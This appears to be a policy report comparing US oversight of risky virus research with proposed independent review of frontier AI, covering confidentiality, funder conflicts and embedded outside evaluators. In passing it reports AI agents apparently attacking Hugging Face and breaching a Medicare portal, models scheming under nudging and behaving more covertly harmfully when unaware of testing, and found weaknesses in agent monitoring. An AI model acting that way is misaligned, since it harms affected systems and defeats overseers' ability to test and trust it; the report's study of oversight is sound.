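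Dangerous experiments on existing models could also escape oversight. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, but researchers can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that.

### How AI work could move

Companies have already moved AI training abroad, though to get chips rather than to escape safety review. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export rules kept out of China. This suggests that large developers can move training when they have enough to gain.

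No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved a training run to avoid safety review, but this is weak reassurance because developers have had almost no compulsory review to avoid. The evidence from biology that rules drive research abroad is also weaker than the warnings suggest. The Congressional Research Service reports an argument that extra rules might push research overseas, but only as a possibility and without an example.

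A company can avoid a rule about release without relocating any work, by keeping the model for its own staff. Developers already use unreleased models in their research, though mostly for ordinary reasons. They would probably do this for longer if release brought heavier duties. There is some evidence that regulation affects where companies launch. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. That decision is not evidence that Meta moved any training.

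Open weights could let researchers get a model without asking a reviewer for access. Once a developer publishes the weights, researchers in any country can download them and run experiments that a reviewer elsewhere would refuse. Researchers already build model organisms from freely available models. It is still a prediction that a team would switch to one of these models, or send the work to colleagues abroad, after a review body refused the work. A national body could still bind researchers in its own country, but it would have trouble detecting an experiment that runs on a few rented computers.

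Developers also hand work to partners. Anthropic used Irregular to run some of its hacking tests, and government institutes receive models to examine. These arrangements bring in outside expertise, and nothing suggests that the companies made them to avoid review. But a developer could use a contractor as Cline used foreign hospitals, or send work to a foreign laboratory as an NIH grant holder did with the Wuhan studies. The NIH Guidelines dealt with part of this problem by covering projects abroad that NIH funded. An AI law would instead need to hold the developer responsible for any training or testing it commissions.

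## Public or confidential deliberation

A company that must submit a training plan or a dangerous experiment for review will want to know who else will read it. The biological review bodies differed widely in how open they were. The RAC discussed selected gene therapy trials in public, while P3CO's reviewers met in private and the government would not name them.

Supporters of open review argue that outsiders can catch mistakes the reviewers missed, and that people are more likely to trust a decision if they can see how reviewers reached it. Published discussions also help other reviewers. Some local biosafety committees, for example, relied on the RAC's discussions when they judged trials of their own.

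Supporters of closed review reply that some details are dangerous to publish, and that intelligence officials can't describe a threat in public. Companies may also hold back trade secrets if rivals are listening. At the RAC, investigators' reluctance to share safety data similarly delayed the first approval of a gene transfer trial. Researchers may resent the attention too. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Overhaul Recommended for Gene-Therapy Review* (2013), some argued that gene therapy should no longer face special public scrutiny.

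The two sides often have different information and readers in mind. In *Balancing Transparency and Security*, a set of slides on ethics, Resnik asks "Transparency to whom?" He lists peer reviewers, other scientists, groups such as health officials and the police, and the general public, and notes that each may need to know different things.

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most committees that the US government creates to get outside advice. It applied to both the RAC and the NSABB.

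The NSABB's charter, which NIH publishes, shows how the Act works in practice. The government must announce every meeting and hold it in public unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services closes it and names the legal exception that applies, such as those for classified information, trade secrets or personal privacy. If any session is closed, the government must prepare an annual report with the date, the place and a summary of the board's activities and recommendations. The board votes on recommendations in public unless the meeting is closed, and anyone can inspect its records except those exempt under freedom of information law.

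The charter also prevents the government from getting its advice from a small private group. Working groups can draft recommendations, but the full board must discuss them, and working groups normally can't report directly to a federal official.

These rules allow secrecy when a subject calls for it. The NSABB's list of past meetings includes a closed session in September 2005 to review confidential information, probably the 1918 flu papers, and another in January 2007 for a national security briefing. The board also debated the H5N1 papers in closed session. The RAC used open meetings mainly to examine individual projects.

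Outsiders can have little influence even when a meeting is open. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) describe a webcast meeting on 27 January 2023, at which the board considered 13 draft recommendations in two and a quarter hours. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that one proposed standard required researchers to know an unrealistic amount about how a pathogen would spread. Mark Denison, a board member, agreed that the draft might be too broad. The board then voted unanimously for the recommendations, with clarifications that would not change their "spirit and intent". Working groups had already done most of the drafting, although the public had been able to comment on an earlier version.

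The Act does not cover a committee made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The government could therefore have its own staff review AI projects in private, but if it appointed outside experts to an advisory panel, it would normally have to open the meetings or justify closing them.

### Why P3CO's reviews were confidential

P3CO appears to have fallen into that gap, since its chair told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the review group consisted of HHS officials. GAO's *High-Risk Research* (2023) criticised HHS for publishing the review criteria without explaining how the group applied them. HHS also published the fields of expertise the group should include, but not the members' qualifications. According to U.S. Right to Know, only the NSABB, a few members of Congress and people involved in the process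 knew who was in the group.

The secrecy made it harder for GAO to judge whether the group had enough technical expertise. This is more serious than leaving the public curious, because Congress relies on its auditors to check what the public can't see.

HHS gave several reasons for confidentiality. Agency staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The group reviewed proposals before they were funded, so publishing the details could give away researchers' ideas. NIH added that reviewers needed confidentiality to criticise proposals frankly.

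The threats are a good reason for HHS to withhold the members' names, but not their qualifications. NIH already publishes how it selects reviewers for ordinary grants and what rules they must follow. Similarly, the need for frank discussion is a stronger argument for meeting in private than for withholding the reasons for a decision.

HHS published some results. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that by July 2025 a government website described four projects that NIH had referred for review. Researchers had changed three to make them acceptable for funding, and the fourth received no money. For two projects, the website reported the group's conclusion that no feasible, less risky method could answer the same question. Readers had little means of checking that conclusion, and critics of gain-of-function research often dispute such claims.

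Federal officials received more information than the public did. In December 2024, for example, HHS agencies sent the White House a report on the risks they had found in dual-use projects and the precautions taken. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they didn't publish this information because they weren't required to. Officials at two other HHS agencies supported publishing general figures, such as how many projects reviewers had turned down because of the risks.

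Meanwhile, NIH was making local review more open. It told institutions to post the minutes of biosafety committee meetings held on or after 1 June 2025, and it began publishing the committees' membership lists. So a university's biosafety committee had to reveal more about its work than the national group that reviewed the most dangerous proposals.

### The 2023 reforms and the new review body

The government asked the NSABB in January 2020 how to balance security and openness, according to NSABB (2022), but the pandemic interrupted the board's work. At its January 2023 meeting, the board responded by recommending more openness in both federal and local review and asking the government to share a summary of the factors behind its funding decisions. NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations* had asked the government only to "consider" sharing a summary.

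The NSABB did not ask for public P3CO meetings. It thought the review group had the right expertise and that confidentiality protected personal and commercial information. According to the board's recorded discussion, some members of the public wrongly believed that officials made decisions in secret, probably because officials announced decisions afterwards and kept names out of the records. This impression was understandable, since the public did not know who the reviewers were or how they reasoned.

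HHS neither accepted nor rejected GAO's 2023 recommendations to publish more about the group's expertise and methods, and it had not carried them out by December 2025. HHS told GAO it would be open about the research and its precautions once a new policy was in place. That policy came out in July 2026 and created the ITPRB.

| | NSABB | P3CO review group | ITPRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Names published | Names withheld | Must provide names and confirm that members have no conflicts of interest |
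| Meetings | Public unless the Secretary closes them | Private | No stated rule |
| Results | Published reports; annual report on closed sessions | Short project descriptions online | Annual public report on its recommendations |
| Grounds for withholding | Exceptions set by law | Staff safety, privacy, intellectual property and frank discussion | National security, research safety and security, business secrets, personal information and intellectual property |

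The ITPRB should be more open than P3CO, but the U.S. government left several gaps in the rules. The body must provide its members' names, though not necessarily to the public. Its annual report must cover its recommendations, but the rules don't explicitly require it to give reasons. The "safety and security of research activities" could alone be grounds for withholding a great deal, because almost any detail of a dangerous experiment could bear on it.

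The White House will receive fuller information. Funding agencies must send it annual reports on the research the ITPRB reviews, along with anything institutions have reported about dangerous research funded by other sources. Agencies must treat those institutional reports as confidential business information where appropriate. If a similar rule applied to AI companies, the public might learn little about privately funded work.

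The policy calls for officials and subject-matter experts on the ITPRB. If some of those experts come from outside government, the Federal Advisory Committee Act may apply and fill some of these gaps. But the policy does not mention the Act and requires only that the ITPRB's procedures be "consistent with applicable law".

### Who should see what in an AI review

An AI review produces at least four kinds of information: the fact that it took place, the decision, the reasons and the technical detail. These carry different risks, so a board can decide separately whether to publish each one. The table below shows one way to divide them into public and confidential information.

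| Information | Who could safely see it | When to hold some back |
|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Everyone | For a short time, if the date would reveal a company's plans to its rivals |
| The decision and any conditions | Everyone | If a condition would point attackers to a weakness that nobody has fixed |
| The reasons | Everyone in summary; government and vetted experts in full | If the reasons rely on intelligence or describe a usable method of attack |
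| Technical detail | The government, and vetted experts for the parts they need | By default |

Publishing the first two would let outsiders count how often a board refused a project or asked for changes. P3CO's critics and defenders could agree on how few cases it had, though they argued for years over what the small number meant.

A review body's reasons are harder to publish safely than its decisions, but they are also more useful. When the Commerce Department lifted its suspension of Claude Fable 5 without a technical explanation, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had fixed a dangerous flaw or the government had overreacted. The department could have explained this in a short summary without revealing how to get around the safeguards.

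The reporting system proposed by Kolt and colleagues is a good basis for handling the more sensitive material. Only the government would see details of a model's design, its training data and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. A report on a cyberattack by a model, for instance, could explain what the model did without revealing how the company trained it.

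A company would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Reports to rivals could omit the company's name, but trusted government agencies would still see it. A company could also share evidence of an especially dangerous ability with only certain agencies, so a biosecurity office might see material that a trade office would not.

It isn't always obvious who should see which information. Kolt and colleagues point out that rivals should learn about a new method for controlling a model if it improves safety, but the company may want to keep it as a commercial advantage. They also warn that if companies must disclose their test results, some may test less thoroughly to avoid finding anything embarrassing or legally damaging. Legal protection for companies that report honestly might reduce that risk.

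The proposal does not include the general public among the recipients. Illinois will require redacted audit reports, which will partly fill this gap. But a company that chooses its own redactions may be tempted to call an embarrassing failure a trade secret. It would be safer for an official to approve each redaction on a stated ground, much as the Secretary must do before closing an NSABB meeting.

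Vetted experts also need a secure way to receive the material. The government had no such system for the H5N1 papers, and an AI board should set one up before its first difficult case.

### Two disclosures in 2026

The public waited just over six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended for a detailed account of it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. According to Fortune, OpenAI published its report on 26 August, alongside reports by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

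Publication corrected the belief that only one or two agents had carried out the attack. A few investigators reached this finding by working with confidential material at OpenAI's offices, rather than through open deliberation, and then published what they had learned. An AI board could also examine material privately and publish its findings. But the company decides what the investigators may examine, unless the law gives them a right of access.

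The other case concerned a breach of the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government weeks after learning of the breach. Keeping a breach from the public can be reasonable while engineers repair the system, but keeping it from the government that runs the system is much harder to justify, because the government can't look for damage or warn anyone until it knows.

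A tiered system therefore needs deadlines as well as a list of recipients. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether timing should depend on a fixed number of days or on how dangerous a model is. Illinois's 72-hour deadline covers only reports to state authorities. A stronger rule would also require the company to tell the owner of any system its models had entered.

### What would settle the dispute

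The best evidence for open review would be serious errors that closed reviewers missed and outsiders found once the reviews were published. No such evidence exists for P3CO yet, because the public has seen only brief descriptions of four projects. HHS could release the full files after a delay, with the hazardous details removed, and ask independent virologists to look for mistakes. Four cases wouldn't prove much, but they would be more informative than the current debate, in which both sides rely on assumptions about how careful the reviews were.

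An AI board could run a better test from the start by giving the same safety case to a small closed panel and a larger group of vetted experts, then counting the serious flaws that only the larger group found. It could also publish redacted versions of some cases and see whether the public found flaws that both groups had missed.

Supporters of secrecy also need evidence. They could look for attacks that used details from a published review, or for companies that gave a closed panel safety data they had withheld from an open one. If openness neither helped attackers nor led companies to withhold data, and outsiders kept finding errors, a board should publish more. If outsiders found nothing new, the main reason to publish the board's reasoning would be public trust, and a summary might be enough.

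## Reviewers who depend on the sponsor of the research

Under P3CO, the agency that funded the research decided which projects the review panel would see. Even if a panel publishes its reasons, outsiders learn nothing from them about the projects that never reached it.

For most of the disputed virus work, that agency was the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH. NIAID set research priorities, chose which proposals to fund and defended them in public. It also decided whether a proposal was dangerous enough to refer to HHS.

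This could affect staff's decisions even if they acted in good faith. By the time they considered a referral, scientists had already judged the proposal to be good research. Referring it meant delaying, and possibly losing, a project the institute wanted. Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, note that funders' leading role in overseeing their own research raises concerns about "perceived or actual conflicts of interest".

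### Why referral mattered more than the committee

The P3CO committee had no way to call in a project that NIH had kept back. Such a limit can matter more than how well a committee judges the projects it sees. If a funder's staff refer only four of ten dangerous proposals, even a committee that never makes a mistake can deal with only those four. If the staff refer eight, a mediocre committee that judges three-quarters of them correctly will deal with six.

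In *Statement for the Record*, written for a Senate hearing, Parker (2024) counts only three projects that NIAID forwarded to HHS between 2017 and 2019. Parker, a former commander of the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, thinks confusion may partly explain the low number. The framework came with no detailed guidelines for funders or researchers, no public criteria for identifying projects that needed referral, and no money to implement it.

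To find out whether NIAID referred so few proposals because of confusion, a conflict of interest, or a real shortage of dangerous proposals, someone outside NIH would have to read a sample of the proposals it didn't refer.

### The EcoHealth grant

The best-known case is the coronavirus study in Wuhan. In 2014 NIAID began funding EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which would build hybrid bat viruses and test them in human cells and mice.

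In May 2016 NIAID staff wrote to EcoHealth that the work appeared to fall under the 2014 funding pause, and asked for its view. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, argued that it did not. In July NIAID agreed, but added a rule that work must stop if a hybrid grew too well. The Intercept, a news site, later reported that Daszak had proposed much of the rule's wording.

After P3CO replaced the pause, NIH again decided that the project did not need the department's review. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress in October 2021 that the work did not meet the definition because the bat viruses had not been shown to infect people. He said NIH had added the growth rule out of caution.

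The rule is awkward for NIH's position because staff thought an unexpected increase in growth was plausible enough to need a stopping point, but did not ask the HHS committee whether it was plausible enough for a full review. The committee had no grant to protect, though it might still have agreed with NIH.

Tabak's letter also disclosed that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than mice infected with the original virus. He called the result unexpected and said EcoHealth had violated the terms of its grant by not reporting it right away. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in a progress report in April 2018. Either NIH had the information for more than three years without acting on it, or its safeguard depended on a grant holder that did not comply. In January 2023 the HHS Inspector General found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively, and two years later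 HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

People still disagree about whether the project should have gone to the committee. Anthony Fauci, who led NIAID throughout, has insisted that the United States did not fund gain-of-function research in China, according to The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026). Tabak told a House panel in 2024 that NIH had funded such research in the "generic" sense, but not the kind that required special review. Critics reply that this only restates NIH's own reading of the definition, and that someone else should have made that judgment.

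None of this settles how COVID-19 began. Tabak wrote that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it. The referral would raise the same questions even if the pandemic had started in a market. The biologist Alina Chan similarly argues in a New York Times essay, quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, that the hazards remain whichever account of the origin is true, and that the rules need enforcement by "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it".

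### What a funder can do that an outsider can't

*Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* (Wolinetz, 2024) defended P3CO at the same Senate hearing as Parker. Because the review came before the funding decision, officials could refuse the project or write safety measures into the award. Universities usually treat such conditions like law, since breaking them can cost the whole institution its grants.

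A funder can also reach laboratories that a national regulator can't. Wolinetz gives the example of foreign facilities that had to accept inspections by American select-agent officials as a condition of their grants, although American law did not apply to them. NIH could at least set conditions on the research it funded in Wuhan, where a separate American regulator would have had no authority.

Funders also employ people who know the science, and under P3CO the HHS committee added wider expertise. Wolinetz warns against letting a vocal minority of scientists shape policy, and an independent board could have that problem if opponents of the research filled its seats. Wolinetz had previously run NIH's science policy office, so she is defending a system she helped to administer. She concedes that reviewing proposals before funding made the process less transparent.

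These are good reasons to keep funders involved, but funders can be involved without making the referral decision. NIH staff could explain the science to an outside board and write the board's conditions into the grant. Parker prefers the British arrangement, in which the biosafety authority belongs to a department that neither funds life-science research nor runs laboratories. He also doubts that funders use their power firmly, because American agencies have rarely cut off money as a punishment.

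### Three ways to separate review from funding

Reason points out that independent oversight outside the department that funds the research would need an act of Congress. Two of the main remedies would therefore need legislation, while the third is already government policy.

#### The Life Sciences Research Security Board

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. The President would appoint its nine members: an executive director, five life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. The director's appointment would need the Senate's consent.

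Nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could join. No more than four members at a time could be current or former staff or subcontractors of NIAID, the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, or the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Members who had taken part in high-risk research would have to disclose it, and the government's ethics office would decide whether that was a conflict of interest. The President could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct.

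The board would decide by majority vote, normally within 120 days, whether an agency could fund a high-risk project, and its decision would bind the agency. The board would also set the minimum containment and security for the work. In an emergency, an agency could award temporary funding if the board had not answered within 15 days.

The bill deals with referral more thoroughly than P3CO did. Agencies would have to tell the board about every planned life-science award at least 30 days beforehand and include the applicant's sworn statement on whether the research was high-risk. The board could review any proposal, even one that the applicant and the agency both considered safe, and the agency would have to hold the money until the board decided. The board would have the final word on whether the research was high-risk.

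Agency staff could give the board technical help but could not try to influence its decisions on research that their own agency funded. This would keep much of the expertise that Wolinetz values while taking away the funder's control.

The board would be too small to study more than a few of the proposals that agencies had declared safe. It could hire up to 25 people besides the director, with a budget of $30 million a year, and it would receive notice of thousands of awards. The bill also excludes privately funded research, and it covers seasonal flu viruses only if researchers have added genetic material from a more dangerous pathogen.

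Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in March 2025. The Senate's homeland security committee sent it to the full chamber without amendment that September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

#### A separate bioresponsibility agency

Snyder and colleagues propose a larger change. They count at least eight federal programmes, across four agencies and two departments, that share responsibility for safe and secure biological research. They would move most of this work into one agency that reports to the President and is separate from any body that "funds, conducts, or promotes" life-science research. Parker and Epstein are two of the paper's five authors, so it does not independently support their earlier arguments.

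The new agency would regulate all American research, whoever paid for it. Its own panel would review work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Research institutions would handle most dual-use reviews and report the results to the agency, which could overrule them only in extreme circumstances. The agency would also take over the select-agent program and register high-risk laboratories. To find unregistered laboratories, it could monitor sales of equipment rarely used elsewhere, such as the protective suits worn at the highest containment level.

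The agency would treat most breaches as problems to fix and reserve immediate penalties for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. An office separate from its inspectors would answer questions, so that researchers could ask for help without inviting an investigation. Snyder and colleagues note that Switzerland, Canada and the United Kingdom have more unified systems and still do well in the life sciences. Strong research can therefore coexist with independent rules, although the comparison doesn't show that the rules prevented accidents.

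#### The ITPRB

The ITPRB is independent in name, but the agencies that fund the research must set it up and can ignore its advice.

A single body serving every agency is harder for NIH to control than a committee inside NIH's own department would be. The agencies' annual reports to the White House will also go to the national security adviser, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, so officials outside the funding agencies may notice a pattern.

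The new US policy moves the first decision from the funder to the principal investigator, who knows the experiment best but has a larger stake in the answer because they need the grant. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the policy and observes that it puts responsibility squarely on the principal investigator. The main protection against a mistaken or dishonest answer is the optional audits of researchers' negative declarations.

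| | Research Security Board | Bioresponsibility agency | ITPRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it up | Congress | Congress | The funding agencies |
| How it gets cases | Agencies refer them, and the board can take up any planned award | Regulations require researchers to submit them | Researchers, institutions and funders identify them; it may audit some of the rest |
| Force of its decision | Binding on the funder | Binding, with a right of appeal | Recommendation |
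| Privately funded research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Status | Bill before the Senate | Published proposal | Agencies must create it by 18 October 2026 |

### AI companies as their own sponsors

An NIH-funded virus study involved a university, a funding agency and a government department, each with somewhat different interests. A single AI company can propose an experiment, pay for it, decide whether it is risky and review the result. It also hopes to sell the model, whereas NIH earns nothing when a virus study succeeds.

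OpenAI's staff depended on the company whose research they were overseeing when, in June 2026, they let a cyber evaluation continue after an alarm went off. Their mistake may have had nothing to do with money, but nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule them.

A company could reduce the conflict by giving its safety staff the power to stop a project and letting them report directly to the board, though they would still work for the company. A law could go further by copying the call-in power in the Risky Research Review Act. Companies would give an outside reviewer brief notice of all planned frontier runs and tests with safeguards off, and the reviewer would choose which to examine.

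#### Evaluators who need access

Outside evaluators can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them. They need access to its models and records, and often its staff's time. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry that the company won't cooperate again.

Dependence on the sponsor doesn't always make evaluators lenient, as the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. But a company may still determine which questions an investigator can answer, even when it can't control the conclusions.

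A more familiar problem is that developers pay their own auditors. Illinois will forbid developers to make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. Auditors would no longer depend on developers for access if they had a legal right to it.

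#### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Governments can also have conflicts of interest. CAISI, the office that tests frontier models for the US government, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute.

Lutnick made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in government for testing. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But he also told it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The same office was therefore supposed to look for dangers in American models and help protect their makers from foreign rules.

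Placing the office within the institute lets it draw on long experience of measurement and technical standards, and companies may share more with an office that can't punish them. This argument resembles the case for leaving review with NIH and has the same weakness, because an office that relies on voluntary agreements has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests.

The rest of the government has other interests in the same firms. The Commerce Department promotes American AI exports. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A finding that one of their models was unsafe could therefore disrupt the government's plans.

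A government can also be too hard on a company. There is no public evidence that the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026 as a reprisal for the company's lawsuit against the administration, but an independent reviewer would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss. Rules against removing reviewers without good reason would protect companies from political pressure and the public from lenient testing.

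CAISI would fail the test that Snyder and colleagues apply in biology, because it sits in the Commerce Department, which promotes the industry. Several plans for stronger AI oversight have a similar problem. RAND's SAFE-AI option would also put its institute in the Commerce Department, and *Certified Safe* would put its agency in the Energy Department, which conducts AI research in its own laboratories. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress split it up and gave regulation to a separate commission. Congress could leave CAISI to develop tests and advise companies, and give the power to stop a project to an agency with no duty to promote the industry.

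## Finding technical reviewers outside the AI companies

An agency with no duty to promote AI would still need people who can tell a dangerous training plan from a safe one, and most people with that experience work for the companies under review. A national biology board could recruit more widely among people who do comparable laboratory work, because more than a thousand institutions across the country have biosafety committees.

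The contrast is weaker for the most dangerous experiments, because few biologists do them. Michael Osterholm objected to the NSABB's H5N1 review partly because the advisers were themselves involved in similar research.

### How much expertise is outside

Good figures are scarce. The October 2026 Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an estimate from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on safety. A film is a weak source for a headcount, and the estimate doesn't separate company staff from outsiders.

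The size of recent outside teams is better evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three people carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. METR now has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, planned to send six to OpenAI.

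Training a frontier model is so expensive that hardly anyone outside a handful of companies has done it. Testing one is much cheaper, but evaluators still depend on developers for access. METR refuses payment for its risk assessments but accepts model access and free usage from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Academics can download models with published weights, but they need the developer's permission to study an unreleased model.

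The shortage is therefore worse for training than for testing. Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn. It argues that detecting "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, also takes skills that companies don't need to build products. Outside specialists could develop those skills and use them at several companies if such reviews became routine. Apollo would gain work from that arrangement, but its findings give the argument some support.

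Companies also seem to assign few of their experts to check colleagues' decisions. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, and seven got zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

### What outside evaluators have found

METR has the broadest record of work with developers. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with time and access could find weaknesses that the company's own experts had missed.

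METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research at an earlier stage. The review shows that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on for access.

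Outside reviewers' access to AI companies has grown. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. But METR needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

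Apollo's best-known result came in December 2024. Apollo tested six frontier models and found that several could scheme when testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal, according to its *Scheming research*. Because of the nudging, the result doesn't show how often the models would scheme in normal use.

Apollo Research has also found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives a rate of 1 to 2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 percent for experimental models after reinforcement learning. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased. An outsider who sees only a model's answers could therefore judge it safer than it is, so Apollo wants access to models' internal workings.

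The UK's AISI is a public body, so it doesn't need fees from the companies it examines. In its cyber tests, agents sometimes targeted real people and organisations. It recommends further testing when a model outperforms the previous best or when a developer changes it significantly, for example by connecting it to new tools. A reviewer that tested this often would need staff all year.

Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, which revealed the scale of the attack. The investigators first got two days at OpenAI's offices and later four more. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More time and more people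 might have helped this team as much as more expertise.

Universities have expertise too, but their researchers often lack protection. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped organise. Many speakers wanted a "safe harbour", meaning legal and technical protection for outsiders who test models. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already had such protections, and sometimes rewards. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which co-organised the workshop, also called for a pipeline to train more evaluators.

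### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. The paper recommended that outsiders work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

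In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September with a promise of "employee-like access".

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since their December 2025 partnership. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

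METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced in mid-October, is much stronger. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*).

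METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length and concludes that they are useful but fall well short of Altman's promise.

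| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and periods; OpenAI chooses which employees it may interview |
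| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that stay inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

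None of OpenAI's four evaluators is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of them could read internal staff messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

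Apollo has some protection. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it agreed not to hide data just because it makes the company look bad (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal.

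Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much access the arrangement provided. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access, and said that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

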